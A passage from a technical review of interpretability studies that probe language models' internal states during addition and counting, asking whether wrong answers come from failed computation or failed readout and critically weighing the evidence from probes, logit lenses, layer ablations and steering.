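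The balanced data also make the detectors look more useful than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. Among 10,000 ordinary sums, the model would get about 104 wrong, and the detector would flag 99 of those. It would also flag about 495 correct answers, so only one in six flagged answers would be wrong.

The probes worked about as well on subtraction, on operands up to 99,999, and in Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. To test them in a longer task, Sun and colleagues took addition-only problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and replaced the original numbers with random three-digit ones. They asked Gemma to write each step as an equation, then repeated the test with steps in free-form text. The free-form figures below are the best across all layers.

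| Test | Printed digit | Correct digit | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit sums | About 92% | Over 90% | Up to 95.4% |
| Equations in word problems, probes retrained | About 92% | 80–90% | 80–90% |
| Equations in word problems, detectors trained on plain sums | – | – | About 85% |
| Free-form text, probes trained on plain sums | 87.0% | 69.0% | 72.1% |

The transfer to equations suggests that Gemma encodes digits similarly in both settings, but the way the researchers chose equations complicates the result. They used the first wrong equation in each response, or the first equation if all were right. Correct examples therefore always came from the start of a solution, while wrong ones could come later, when one operand is often a running total above 1,000. A detector sensitive to operand size would have an advantage.

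In free-form text, the correct digit became much harder to decode than the printed digit. The data contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so a probe with 69% accuracy overall could be as low as 38% on the wrong ones. The evidence that Gemma's states contain the correct answer when the model makes a mistake is therefore much weaker here than for plain sums.

Finally, the researchers used a detector trained on plain sums to decide which steps Gemma should try again. Of the 685 equations in the word problems, the detector at layer 25 flagged 178 that were wrong and 22 that were right. Roughly half of the equations were wrong, so it must have missed many errors. After each flagged step, the researchers added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and repeated the equation up to the equals sign.

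The best two messages corrected 11.8% of the flagged errors, or 21 of 178, and left all 22 correct answers unchanged. A longer message with a promise to work through the sum step by step corrected only 11. The 21 corrections don't show that Gemma had formed the right result the first time, because the model recalculated with different text in its input.

### From a ring to many waves

The drop in free-form text may be partly a problem with the probes, which Sun and colleagues trained on plain sums. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared number probes trained on synthetic arithmetic prompts with probes trained on ordinary text such as recipes and medical records. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes trained on ordinary text worked in both settings, while those trained on arithmetic prompts worked well only on such prompts.

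Štefánik and colleagues studied models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families, which have a single token for each number from 0 to 999. A ring of ten digits can't distinguish a thousand numbers, so their sinusoidal probe combines many waves. It multiplies the state by a matrix to obtain features $z_j$, and gives each number $n$ the score

$$\text{score}(n) = \sum_j z_j\, a_j \sin(\phi_j + f_j n)$$

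Training sets the amplitude $a_j$, phase $\phi_j$ and frequency $f_j$ of each wave. Waves that repeat every ten numbers can identify the last digit, and slower waves can indicate the number's rough size. The probe predicts the number with the highest total score. For numbers in the input, it was over 90% accurate in most of the layers and models tested, including on numbers absent from its training data.

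The researchers then gave the models prompts of the form "The result of $x_1 \times x_2$ is" and trained probes to predict the correct result. For Llama 3.2 3B, they counted how often a probe at some layer recovered it:

| Operation | Model accuracy | Correct result found when the model was right | Correct result found when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | 98.6% | – |
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 99.97% | 56.8% |
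| Multiplication | 90.4% | 73.9% | 26.3% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.1% | 94.4% |

Štefánik and colleagues infer that models often reach a correct result internally without outputting it. The figures in the last column should be read with caution, because a correct prediction at any layer counts as a success. The probes' average error shrinks from layer to layer, so a series of predictions that ends near the right answer has several chances to hit it on the way. By contrast, 30 independent random guesses among 1,000 possible answers would include the right one only 3% of the time.

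The subtraction figure is based on very few errors, because the model answered only about two in every thousand questions incorrectly. In division, the probes found the correct result equally often whether the model was right or wrong, so finding it doesn't help predict whether the model will output it. Probes that computed the quotient from the operands would produce the same pattern.

The choice of division questions also matters, but the paper does not describe it. A probe could often guess the quotients if many were small, or copy the first operand if many divisors were 1. The model's 5.9% accuracy might also be partly due to the form of its answers, for instance if it tended to continue with words instead of a number.

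Multiplication is the most informative case because the model made a fair number of mistakes and the probes found the correct product much more often when the model was right. The probes found the correct product in 26.3% of the errors. Taken at face value, this means that about a quarter of the errors may be readout failures. In the rest, the correct product either never formed or took a form that the probes could not detect. The 26.3% could be too low, because the probes also missed 26.1% of the products that the model printed correctly, even though the final state must have contained enough information to print them. It could also be too high, because finding the product at any layer counts.

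### Layers that seem to break a result

The same probes may help find the layers that cause errors. Štefánik and colleagues say that a layer "breaks" a result if the probe recovers it just before that layer but not just after. By this measure, the fifth layer broke the correct result in over 10% of all division cases.

A loss of this kind can occur without damage to the result. Suppose two neighbouring probes are each 80% accurate and make their mistakes independently. The first will be right and the second wrong on 16% of the questions, even if the layer between them changes nothing. Real probes tend to share some mistakes, which would reduce the effect but not eliminate it. A layer can also convert a result into a form that the next probe fails to detect.

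As a stronger test, the researchers took the three layers with the most apparent losses for multiplication and division and removed them one at a time. In multiplication, removing layer 4 raised accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%, while removing either of the other two did not help. In division, each of the three deletions eliminated between 27% and 64% of the errors, which implies that accuracy rose from 5.9% to roughly 31% to 66%.

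These large gains show that the removed layers contributed to the errors, but not that they overwrote a finished result. Štefánik and colleagues note that the probes recovered a negligible number of correct results in the lower layers, so there was little for layer 4 to overwrite. Removing it may have helped by changing how later layers performed the calculation. Deleting other layers at a similar depth would show whether the gains are specific to the layers the probes identified.

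The researchers also tried steering. For each number $y$ from 0 to 999, they constructed an artificial state $\mathbf{e}_y$ that the probe would classify as $y$. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they mixed in the artificial state for the right one:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \alpha\,\mathbf{h} + (1 - \alpha)\,\mathbf{e}_y$$

At the best layers, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. States built from the new probe nearly always worked better than those from an earlier sinusoidal probe by Kadlčík and colleagues. The corrections show that later layers respond to at least some of the features the probe detects, which the probe's accuracy alone could not have shown.

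But the method needs to be given the right answer in order to insert it. A correction shows that the model would have printed the right result if it had been present in this form at that layer, but the original state may not have contained that result. The researchers also chose the best value of $\alpha$ for each layer, operation and probe, which makes the gains look larger than a fixed setting would. Steering towards the number that the probe decodes would not require the answer, and would test more directly whether the model already had it.

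### Why a tuned lens gives a different picture

Using a different method to read a model's state can reverse the conclusion about what the state contains. Štefánik and colleagues demonstrated this with numbers two to six tokens long, which they placed in BBC news stories. They tried to recover all the earlier parts of each number from a one-billion-parameter Llama model's state at the number's last token.

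Their sinusoidal probes identified the second-to-last part of a number with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth part back. The tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues' corrected version of the logit lens, recovered number parts from at most two tokens back, and only about half the time. Judged by the tuned lens, the model seems to lose most of a long number almost immediately.

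Štefánik and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens is badly suited to numbers, but its training target also explains much of the difference between it and the sinusoidal probes. They trained the sinusoidal probes to recover earlier parts of the number, whereas a tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output. After the last part of a number, the model's next token is rarely one of the earlier parts, so the lens's training does little to preserve them. Training a linear probe on the earlier parts would help separate the effect of the training target from that of the waves.

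Brauer and colleagues avoided the tuned lens in their study of filler tokens because of this training target. The target also means that, when the model's answer is wrong, a suitably trained probe may recover a correct result that a tuned lens misses.

### Failed additions without a sum

The filler-token study provides the clearest contrast with Gemma. Besides DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues tested Kimi K2, another large open model, on sums of two atomic numbers. They put ten dots before the answer and applied the logit lens at every dot and every layer from 30 to 60 to see which numbers it decoded most strongly from the states. They then subtracted each token's average probability across examples, added up what remained, and ranked the number tokens.

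| Model and outcome | Examples | Both operands in the top two | Sum in the top two | Sum in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, right | 244 | 34.0% | 21.7% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek V3, wrong | 756 | 55.4% | 2.0% | 15.3% |
| Kimi K2, right | 330 | 72.4% | 11.2% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K2, wrong | 670 | 81.8% | 0.7% | 14.0% |

The operands ranked higher when the models failed. Brauer and colleagues attribute this to the missing sum, which otherwise competes with the operands for the top two ranks. DeepSeek showed the same pattern without any dots. In 388 wrong answers, the operands were still somewhat visible at the answer position, but the sum was not.

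A separate experiment shows that the model uses the operands it stores at the dots. For pairs of questions that differed in one element, the researchers copied the stored attention data for certain dots from one question to the other. With 50 dots, copying only the 12 positions where the logit lens had found the first operand raised the source question's answer by 65 places in the model's ranking, compared with 70 places for the whole filler region and 12 for the positions where the lens had not found that operand. DeepSeek answered all the questions in these pairs correctly, so the experiment doesn't establish that it uses the operands in the same way when it answers incorrectly.

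The missing sum points to a computation failure, mainly because it is absent at the dots and in earlier layers. Its absence from the final layers at the answer position adds little evidence, because the logit lens there nearly matches the model's output, so the correct sum can't rank first when the model prints a wrong number.

Brauer and colleagues also checked their findings with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in an intermediate state would affect a late one. The results were nearly the same, but they compared the two lenses only on the 244 questions that DeepSeek answered correctly. The finding that the sum is missing when the model fails still depends on the logit lens.

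The difference from Gemma may therefore come from the method, the task or both. Gemma gets about 99% of its sums right with the operands written in the prompt, whereas DeepSeek had to recall both numbers and got only about a quarter of the answers right. DeepSeek may often have failed to carry out an addition that Gemma nearly completes. Training a probe for the sum on DeepSeek's failures would make the comparison fairer, if the researchers also checked how well the probe could add the operands by itself.

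## Separating column sums, carries and the chosen digit in addition

A probe for the total, or for one of its digits, can't show which step of the addition went wrong. In written addition, each digit of the answer depends on a column sum (the total of the digits in that column) and on the carry from the columns to its right. By probing for these separately, researchers can ask whether a wrong digit came from a wrong column sum, a wrong carry, or a wrong choice of digit when both were right. Researchers disagree about how models add, however, and a model may not have anything like a column sum or a carry.

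### Where and how a model adds

Patching experiments by Stolfo and colleagues suggested that attention brings the operands to the last position and that late MLPs then add information about the result. They also measured the share of all MLPs' combined effect that came from MLPs in the second half of the network at the last token. For GPT-J, this share was 40.2% when the two questions used for patching had different results and 4.4% when they had the same result. It was also low when the model only had to copy a number from the prompt (8.7%) or recall a fact (4.2%). These MLPs therefore seem to help compute results rather than only output numbers.

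The layers with the largest effect at the last token also changed, from 19 and 20 when the results differed to 14–18 when only the operands differed. This fits a more detailed account of the same model in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), in which MLPs 14–18 combine the operands into a total and MLPs 19–27 turn the total into scores for tokens.

They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, each a single token, and approximated the state for a number $a$ with nine functions:

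$$B(a) = \Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\Big]$$

The first function places the numbers along a line. The others place them around four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On each circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 216 and 324 degrees. They add up to 540, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of a 5. On the circle with period 100, 129.6 and 212.4 degrees add up to 342, the position of 95.

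To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in their approximation of an operand's state instead of the real one, and it restored the right answer nearly as well. They could not isolate how the MLPs combine the angles. Their approximation of the total worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B, which may also use other methods. *A Geometric Calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes similar additions on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 in a model that answers questions about months.

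Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, instead describe addition as a collection of partial rules in individual MLP neurons. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, while others respond to properties such as an even first operand. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each slightly raise the score for the answer 158. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to such a rule. When they ablated all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than it fell on other problems.

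Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) give a third account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more interpretable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced which of its features influenced the answer to 36 + 59. One path estimated the total at roughly 92, while a parallel path computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together, these results give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

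These accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds to totals ending in 5 follows a partial rule but could also be detecting a position on the circle with period 10. They differ mainly on whether the model represents the total before it scores the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark think it does. If the total instead emerges only from many neurons' combined contributions to the scores, later layers may have no finished result to mishandle. A probe could still recover the right answer by weighting those contributions differently than the output layer does.

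Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. More rule neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but together they gave slightly less support to the correct token. The sample was small, and the comparison did not include support for the wrong token. Nikankin and colleagues also identified the important components using only problems that the model got right, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark in their patching experiments, so the mechanism could work differently when the model makes a mistake.

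### Errors of exactly ten or a hundred

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Both the circular account and the parallel paths can explain this. Ten is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10, so 85 and 95 have the same position on the circles with those periods and differ only on the slow circle and the line. With parallel paths, a magnitude estimate of 88 instead of 92 would turn 95 into 85.

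Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether the model had failed to carry, which should have made answers that were 10 too low more common among sums whose units digits required a carry. They found no such excess in a statistical test, so they suspected that the later MLPs misread a correct total. GPT-J's final scores rise and fall with a period of ten and tend to favour smaller numbers, which explains why answers 10 too low are the most common error. But the scores could look the same if MLPs 14 to 18 had put the total in slightly the wrong place on the slow circle. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the total's position in the error cases.

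Other models also make errors that are close in digits but not in value. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers differed from the right one in a single digit, often not the units digit. If the model had stored totals as noisy quantities along a line, the most common errors should have been off by 1 or 2.

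Circular probes for the separate digits recovered all the digits of a held-out number 91% of the time in Llama, while a probe for the whole value on a single circle almost never did. To test whether the model uses these digits, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and shifted one digit's representation by five, which should turn 375 into 325 if they changed the tens digit. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a linear intervention. About half of the answers were close to the target. The digit representations therefore affect the output, but the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

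A wrong digit could come from a misread operand, a wrong column sum or a wrong carry. These causes are easier to separate in a model that writes its answer one digit at a time.

### Adding three long numbers

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, an open 36-layer model from Alibaba, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it must work out each carry from columns whose answers it has not yet written. The researchers stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so every state they analysed followed only correct digits.

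They trained probes on the final layer's state at each output digit. For the fifth digit, logistic probes reached these accuracies:

| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model printed | 98.8% |
| Column sum (last digit only) | 98.6% |
| Carry into the column | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% |
| Whether the printed digit was correct | 82.4% |

To explain how all of these could be decodable from one state, Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential. Let $r_p$ be the column sum at position $p$, counted from the left. The carry potential adds up the column sums to the right, each divided by a power of ten:

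$$\Phi_p = \frac{r_{p+1}}{10} + \frac{r_{p+2}}{100} + \cdots$$

The carry $c_p$ is this number rounded down, and the correct digit is the last digit of $r_p + c_p$.

In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the column sums are 5, 14 and 11. At the hundreds digit, the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 5 + 1 = 6. The potential is the total of the last two digits of each number, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, divided by 100.

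Wen and colleagues suggest that the model has only a noisy estimate of the potential, which it rounds down to get the carry:

$$\hat{\Phi}_p = \Phi_p + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \hat{c}_p = \lfloor \hat{\Phi}_p \rfloor$$

If $\delta$ is the fractional part of the potential and $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, then the probability of a wrong carry is approximately

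$$P(\text{wrong carry}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. At a potential of 1.51, the estimate falls below 1 about 0.5% of the time and reaches 2 about 0.7% of the time, so a wrong carry is rare. If 180 replaces 136, the sum is 695 and the potential at the hundreds digit is 1.95. The carry is still 1, but noise above 0.05 now pushes the estimate past the threshold at 2. The probability of this is $Q(0.25)$, or about 40%, and the model then prints 7 instead of 6.

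### How a wrong carry can leave the right digit decodable

Suppose the carry estimate for 123 + 392 + 180 is 2.04. The model adds a carry of 2 to the hundreds column sum of 5 and prints 7. It never forms the correct digit, 6, so this is a computation failure.

A probe may still return 6. An estimate of 2.04 is only just above the threshold, where the model is often wrong. If the training data include many errors, the probe can learn to map estimates just above the threshold to the lower carry. A probe for the printed digit can instead reproduce the model's rule and return 7. Both digits can then be decoded from the same state, even though the carry estimate is wrong.

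The formula shows how well such a probe could do. With the noise set to 0.05, the value that Wen and colleagues fitted for Qwen3-4B, about 4% of carries would be wrong in sums of three random numbers. If the probe receives only the exact column sum and the noisy estimate, and the data contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its best rule is to predict that the model chose the wrong carry whenever the estimate is within about 0.09 of a threshold. This rule would give the correct digit in about 96% of the cases where the model was wrong and 86% of those where it was right, or 91% overall.

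Sun and colleagues reported a similar overall accuracy for Gemma on balanced data. If the model's errors cluster near carry thresholds, their result could therefore arise even if the model never computes the correct digit.

With the ordinary mix of right and wrong answers, the same imaginary probe would be most accurate if it always predicted the printed digit, and would recover none of the errors. Wen and colleagues do not separately report how accurate the probes in the table are on errors. But in another experiment, they replaced each printed digit with the output of a neural-network probe for the correct digit, which corrected 31.7% of the errors. They do not describe balancing right and wrong answers for this probe, so the state probably contains more information about the correct digit than a single noisy estimate would provide.

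### Errors near the thresholds

The strongest evidence for carry errors comes from comparing operands with outputs, without probes. Wen and colleagues calculated the carry potential from the operands and compared it with how often the model's digit was off by one. These errors were common when the carry potential was near a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two. There is no obvious reason for column-sum errors to depend on how close the columns to the right are to a carry threshold, so this pattern suggests that the carry was wrong.

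The formula fitted the error rates for Qwen3-4B with an $R^2$ of 0.80. The fitted noise rose from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with a slightly worse fit. The first and last digits of the answer did not follow this pattern, and no carry enters the last digit.

However, noise of 0.05 seems too small to explain most of the errors. If each carry had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the model would get about two thirds of its ten-digit sums entirely right, but it got 28.1% right. The noise may be larger in some columns, or the model may often make other kinds of mistake.

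The error curve also can't show whether the noise affects the estimate or the threshold. An accurate potential of 1.95 compared with a threshold that has shifted to 1.94 gives the same wrong carry as an estimate of 2.01 compared with a threshold of 2. The model computed the potential correctly only in the first case. Wen and colleagues put the noise in the estimate in their formula, but they conclude that models often keep a correct potential and fail when they select the token.

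The curve also does not prove that the model represents the potential as a continuous quantity. A model that looked only one column ahead would also make its errors near whole numbers. If it treated any carry from further right as zero, all of those errors would be just above the threshold. Qwen also made errors just below it, such as one at 1.96, so a model of this kind would have to guess the missing carry to produce the same errors.

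### Where the signals appear

Neural-network probes trained at every layer could barely decode the column sum, the correct digit or the printed digit before layer 24, where accuracy for all three rose sharply. As with Gemma, there is no sign that the correct digit becomes decodable before the wrong one. The logit lens did not reliably decode either digit until about layer 30.

The rise at layer 24 may not mean that the model adds there. Attention could be bringing the operand digits to the output position at this layer, with the probe computing their sum. Wen and colleagues don't report probes for the operand digits like those Sun and colleagues used for Gemma.

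The carry became decodable from the outputs of attention blocks in sharp steps, and the MLP outputs mostly followed. This seems to conflict with the evidence from GPT-J, where attention moves operands and MLPs compute the result. But the carry might be decodable from an attention block's output simply because that output contains digits from the columns to the right.

### Correcting the printed digit

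To correct errors while the model is running, Wen and colleagues use one probe for the last digit of the column sum and another for the carry potential. They add the two decoded values and replace the printed digit if it differs from the result.

A tolerance makes the check less strict. For 123 + 392 + 180, suppose the model prints 7 and the probes return a column sum of 5 and a potential of 1.93. With no tolerance, the carry is 1 and the method changes the 7 to a 6. With a tolerance of 0.1, the potential could be anywhere from 1.83 to 2.03, so a carry of 2 is also plausible and the method keeps the 7. The tolerance prevents false alarms near the thresholds, but the theory predicts that most errors also occur there.

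| Method, Qwen3-4B | Errors corrected | Correct digits kept | Digits right | Whole sums right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 86.3% | 28.1% |
| Probe for the correct digit | 31.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% | 30.0% |
| Two probes, no tolerance | 44.4% | 94.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| Two probes, tolerance 0.1 | 30.5% | 98.1% | 89.6% | 32.4% |

Out of 10,000 digits, the model would get about 1,374 wrong. With no tolerance, the method would correct about 610 of these but change about 510 correct digits to wrong ones, and fewer whole sums would be right than with no correction. With a tolerance of 0.1, it would correct about 420 digits and make about 160 correct ones wrong.

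On twelve-digit addition, the single probe for the correct digit raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 93.3% to 95.5%. The two-probe method, with a tolerance of 0.1, raised it to 94.6%.

The corrections show that the right information is decodable in some cases where the model prints the wrong digit, but not that the model uses it. Wen and colleagues see them as causal evidence that the model keeps this information. However, they trained both probes on true column sums and potentials, and the method replaces the model's output instead of changing its internal state.

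### Are the column sums right?

Wen and colleagues inferred which carry the model used rather than observing it directly. They assumed that the column sum was right, so a digit one too low meant a carry one too low.

To check this assumption, they trained a neural network to predict the full column sum, from 0 to 27, on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. It was 89.35% accurate for the fifth digit, so by the bound given earlier it must have been right for at least 78.7% of the wrong answers. At that position, 657 of the 705 errors were off by one, as carry errors would be. If a wrong column sum were equally likely to produce any of the nine wrong digits, two of which are off by one, the other 48 errors would imply about 62 column-sum errors, or 9% of the total.

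Another experiment, covering all output positions, suggests a larger share. The researchers replaced one of the correction method's two probes with the true value and used no tolerance, so the method always printed the column sum plus the carry. With the true carry, the result was right only when the column-sum probe was right, which happened in 69.3% of the error cases and 99.0% of the cases where the model was right. With the true column sum instead, the carry probe was right in 65.4% of the error cases. With both probes in place, the method corrected 42.3% of the error cases.

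From these three figures, one can estimate how often each probe was right when the model was wrong, ignoring the few cases where two mistakes cancel out:

| Column-sum probe | Carry probe | Share of error cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 42% |
| Right | Wrong | 27% |
| Wrong | Right | 23% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8% |

Only about a quarter of the errors are in the second row, where most would be if a faulty carry estimate were the usual cause and the probes read what the model used. The largest group is what one would expect from readout failures, although the probes could also be calculating the right values from other information in the state. The column-sum probe was wrong in nearly a third of the error cases.

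The model's column sum may still have been right in some of those cases. The final state strongly represents the printed digit, so a probe may partly compute the column sum by subtracting the carry from that digit. A wrong printed digit would then skew its estimate. Still, the assumption that column sums are nearly always right looks less secure than the 98.6% accuracy in the first table suggests.

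Wen and colleagues conclude from the same experiment that the carry is the main bottleneck, because supplying the true carry raised the share of correct digits to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. Much of this difference comes from digits the model had already got right. The carry probe turned 5.4% of them into errors, compared with 1.0% for the column-sum probe. On the digits the model had got wrong, the two true values helped almost equally.

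### Final-layer states and two-dimensional maps

Wen and colleagues base much of their account on maps of the final layer's states, made with UMAP, a method that places points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The states form ten groups, one for each printed digit, with threads running between neighbouring groups. States on the same thread have column sums with the same last digit, and their position along it varies with the carry potential. States that lead to errors tend to lie between the groups.

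UMAP can distort distances and make separate groups look connected. A linear projection showed the ten groups but not the threads, although it captured only 18% of the variation in the states. When the researchers used a version of UMAP that keeps successive layers aligned, the threads looked disconnected. They attribute this disconnection to the method.

They also measured distances in the full 2,560-dimensional space. For most column sums, the distance from the average state with a carry of 1 was smallest at intermediate potentials and grew as the potential rose or fell. This shows that the ordering is not just an effect of the map. But three separate clusters, one for each carry, would give a similar V-shaped pattern, so the evidence for a continuous quantity depends on the states between those clusters.

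It is also unsurprising that errors lie between digit groups at the final layer, because only the output layer comes after it and a state near the boundary between two digits gives them similar scores. Any uncertainty about the carry, the column sum or an operand could put a state there.

The same problem affects their steering experiment. For sums whose column sum ended in 3, they pushed final-layer states along the direction from correct 4s with a carry of 1 to correct 5s with a carry of 2. One wrongly printed 5, with a potential of 1.96, became a 4 after a push of about 0.1 in the reverse direction, while a correct 5 with a potential of 2.36 needed about 0.5. But a push from typical 4s towards typical 5s at the final layer should raise the score for 5 whether or not the direction represents a carry. The size of the push needed may just reflect how far apart the scores for 4 and 5 were.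 Steering at layer 24, where the carry becomes clearly decodable, would better test whether later layers use the carry.

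## Comparing what a probe reads with what the output layer reads

Researchers can read the same internal state with a trained probe and with the model's own output layer. If the probe returns the correct answer but the output layer gives a wrong answer the highest score, this is evidence of a readout failure. Several studies from 2026 make this comparison on counting tasks.

Counting suits the comparison because the numbers 1 to 9 are usually single tokens, so each possible answer has one score. Researchers can also change the count without changing the question. Some models miscount more than half the time, so a probe's overall accuracy reflects its performance on errors more than it would in addition, where Gemma rarely makes them.

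### One state, two readings

The cleanest comparison is in *RepProbe*, where Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) asked models that process video to count repeated exercise movements in clips containing 1 to 20 complete repetitions. For the two most accurate general-purpose models, they took the final layer's state at the last prompt token, the state the output layer uses to start the answer. They trained a logistic probe on these states from 1,000 labelled clips and tested it on clips from other source videos. They also tested both models on synthetic four-second clips showing, for example, a flashing disc.

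| Average error, in repetitions | Model's answer, all counts | Probe, all counts | Model's answer, 14–20 | Probe, 14–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, real video | 3.91 | 2.49 | 6.35 | 2.75 |
| Qwen3-VL, real video | 7.88 | 3.05 | 13.43 | 3.54 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, synthetic | 7.75 | 0.62 | 13.95 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL, synthetic | 7.77 | 0.59 | 13.91 | 0.58 |

Random guesses would be off by 6.65 on average, and always answering 10 would be off by 5. Qwen3-VL's answers were therefore worse than random guesses, while the probes beat both strategies easily.

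Khoshnoodi and Bargal argue that the fault must lie in the output pathway, because a linear probe has no more capacity than the output layer.

The probe and the output layer are trained differently. The probe was trained on 1,000 clips labeled with the correct count and only has to distinguish 20 counts, while the output layer has fixed weights that must score every token in the vocabulary.

The results on synthetic clips suggest that a probe can gain a lot from its labels. Both models received about 16 frames per clip, so a clip with 20 flashes had fewer frames than flashes, and neither the models nor the probes could have counted the flashes one by one. The probes still came within one of the right count more than 90% of the time for counts of 14 to 20. They may have learned which pattern of frames goes with which label. If so, the final state retained the pattern but the model never turned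 it into a count, which would be a computation failure.

The comparison is also less exact for counts above 9 if a model writes 14 as a 1 followed by a 4. The state at the end of the prompt then only has to produce the 1, and a later state produces the 4. Khoshnoodi and Bargal therefore also compared the scores for the single-token words "one" to "twenty". Each model kept scoring the same word highest, "fifteen" for Qwen3-VL and "eighteen" for Cosmos-Reason2. In this test the output layer and the probe use the same state, and the output layer hardly responds to the count. However, the prompt had asked for an integer, so the models were not going to answer with a word.

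### Lists of up to 15 words

Models had more trouble with two-digit answers in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested seven models by asking how many words were in a bracketed list of 3 to 15 words. On 520 lists of common words, the models' accuracy ranged from 30% to 89%.

They then trained a linear regression to predict the true length from the last layer's state at the answer position, and rounded its output. When a model's answer was wrong, the probe still recovered the true length 85% to 96% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled lengths were right about 7% of the time, and always guessing the most common true length among the errors would have been right 11% to 26% of the time. A probe trained on the printed number recovered it in only 40% to 76% of the errors, so the first probe was not simply reading the printed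 answer.

Qwen 2.5 32B often gave an even answer for a list with an odd number of words. Of the cases where the probe was right and this model was wrong, 69% were lists of 11, 13 or 15 words. Qwen writes each of these numbers as two tokens, and the first should always be 1. Given that 1 for lists of 11 words, the model assigned a probability of 88.5% to 2 as the next digit and 11.1% to the correct 1. The error therefore arises at the second digit. If the probe read the state before the first digit, it found the right count one position before the state that the output layer reads to produce the second. Probing again after the first digit would show whether the count was still decodable there.

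Ait Hou and colleagues warn that a successful probe doesn't prove that the output layer responds to the same direction. Their probe, trained on lists of 3 to 10 words, predicted about 10 for every longer list and was never right, so counts may not lie along one straight line that continues indefinitely.

### Letter counts across the layers

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tracked both readings through the network. They tested Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, so guessing would be right a third of the time, and the models did only slightly better. Without instruction tuning, Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

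For each letter and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict how often the letter occurred in a word. They used 1,000 words for each count, with separate words for training and testing. At the last token of the word, probe accuracy was above 80% in most layers of every model. If the models were wrong on two thirds of these words too, an overall probe accuracy of 80% would mean the probe was right on at least 70% of the words the model got wrong.

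Probe accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, it stayed below 80% at every layer, so some errors may arise because information about the count does not fully reach that position.

The probes may also have detected spelling instead of a count. Each probe predicts the count of a single letter, so a probe for p can work out the number of p's from a representation of how the word is spelled, even if the model hasn't counted anything. Datta and colleagues did not use control tasks, because a probe can't memorise the counts for words it has never seen. It could still get those counts from the spelling. One test would be to ask the model about a different letter. If the probe for p worked just as well when the prompt asked about the letter a, its success would not show that the model had counted the p's.

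To find where the correct answer loses ground, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens before each attention and MLP block. They used about 100 wrong answers and measured the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{printed answer}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

The gap widened most in the last two layers:

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, second-to-last layer | 4 points | Negligible |
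| Attention, final layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| MLP, final layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

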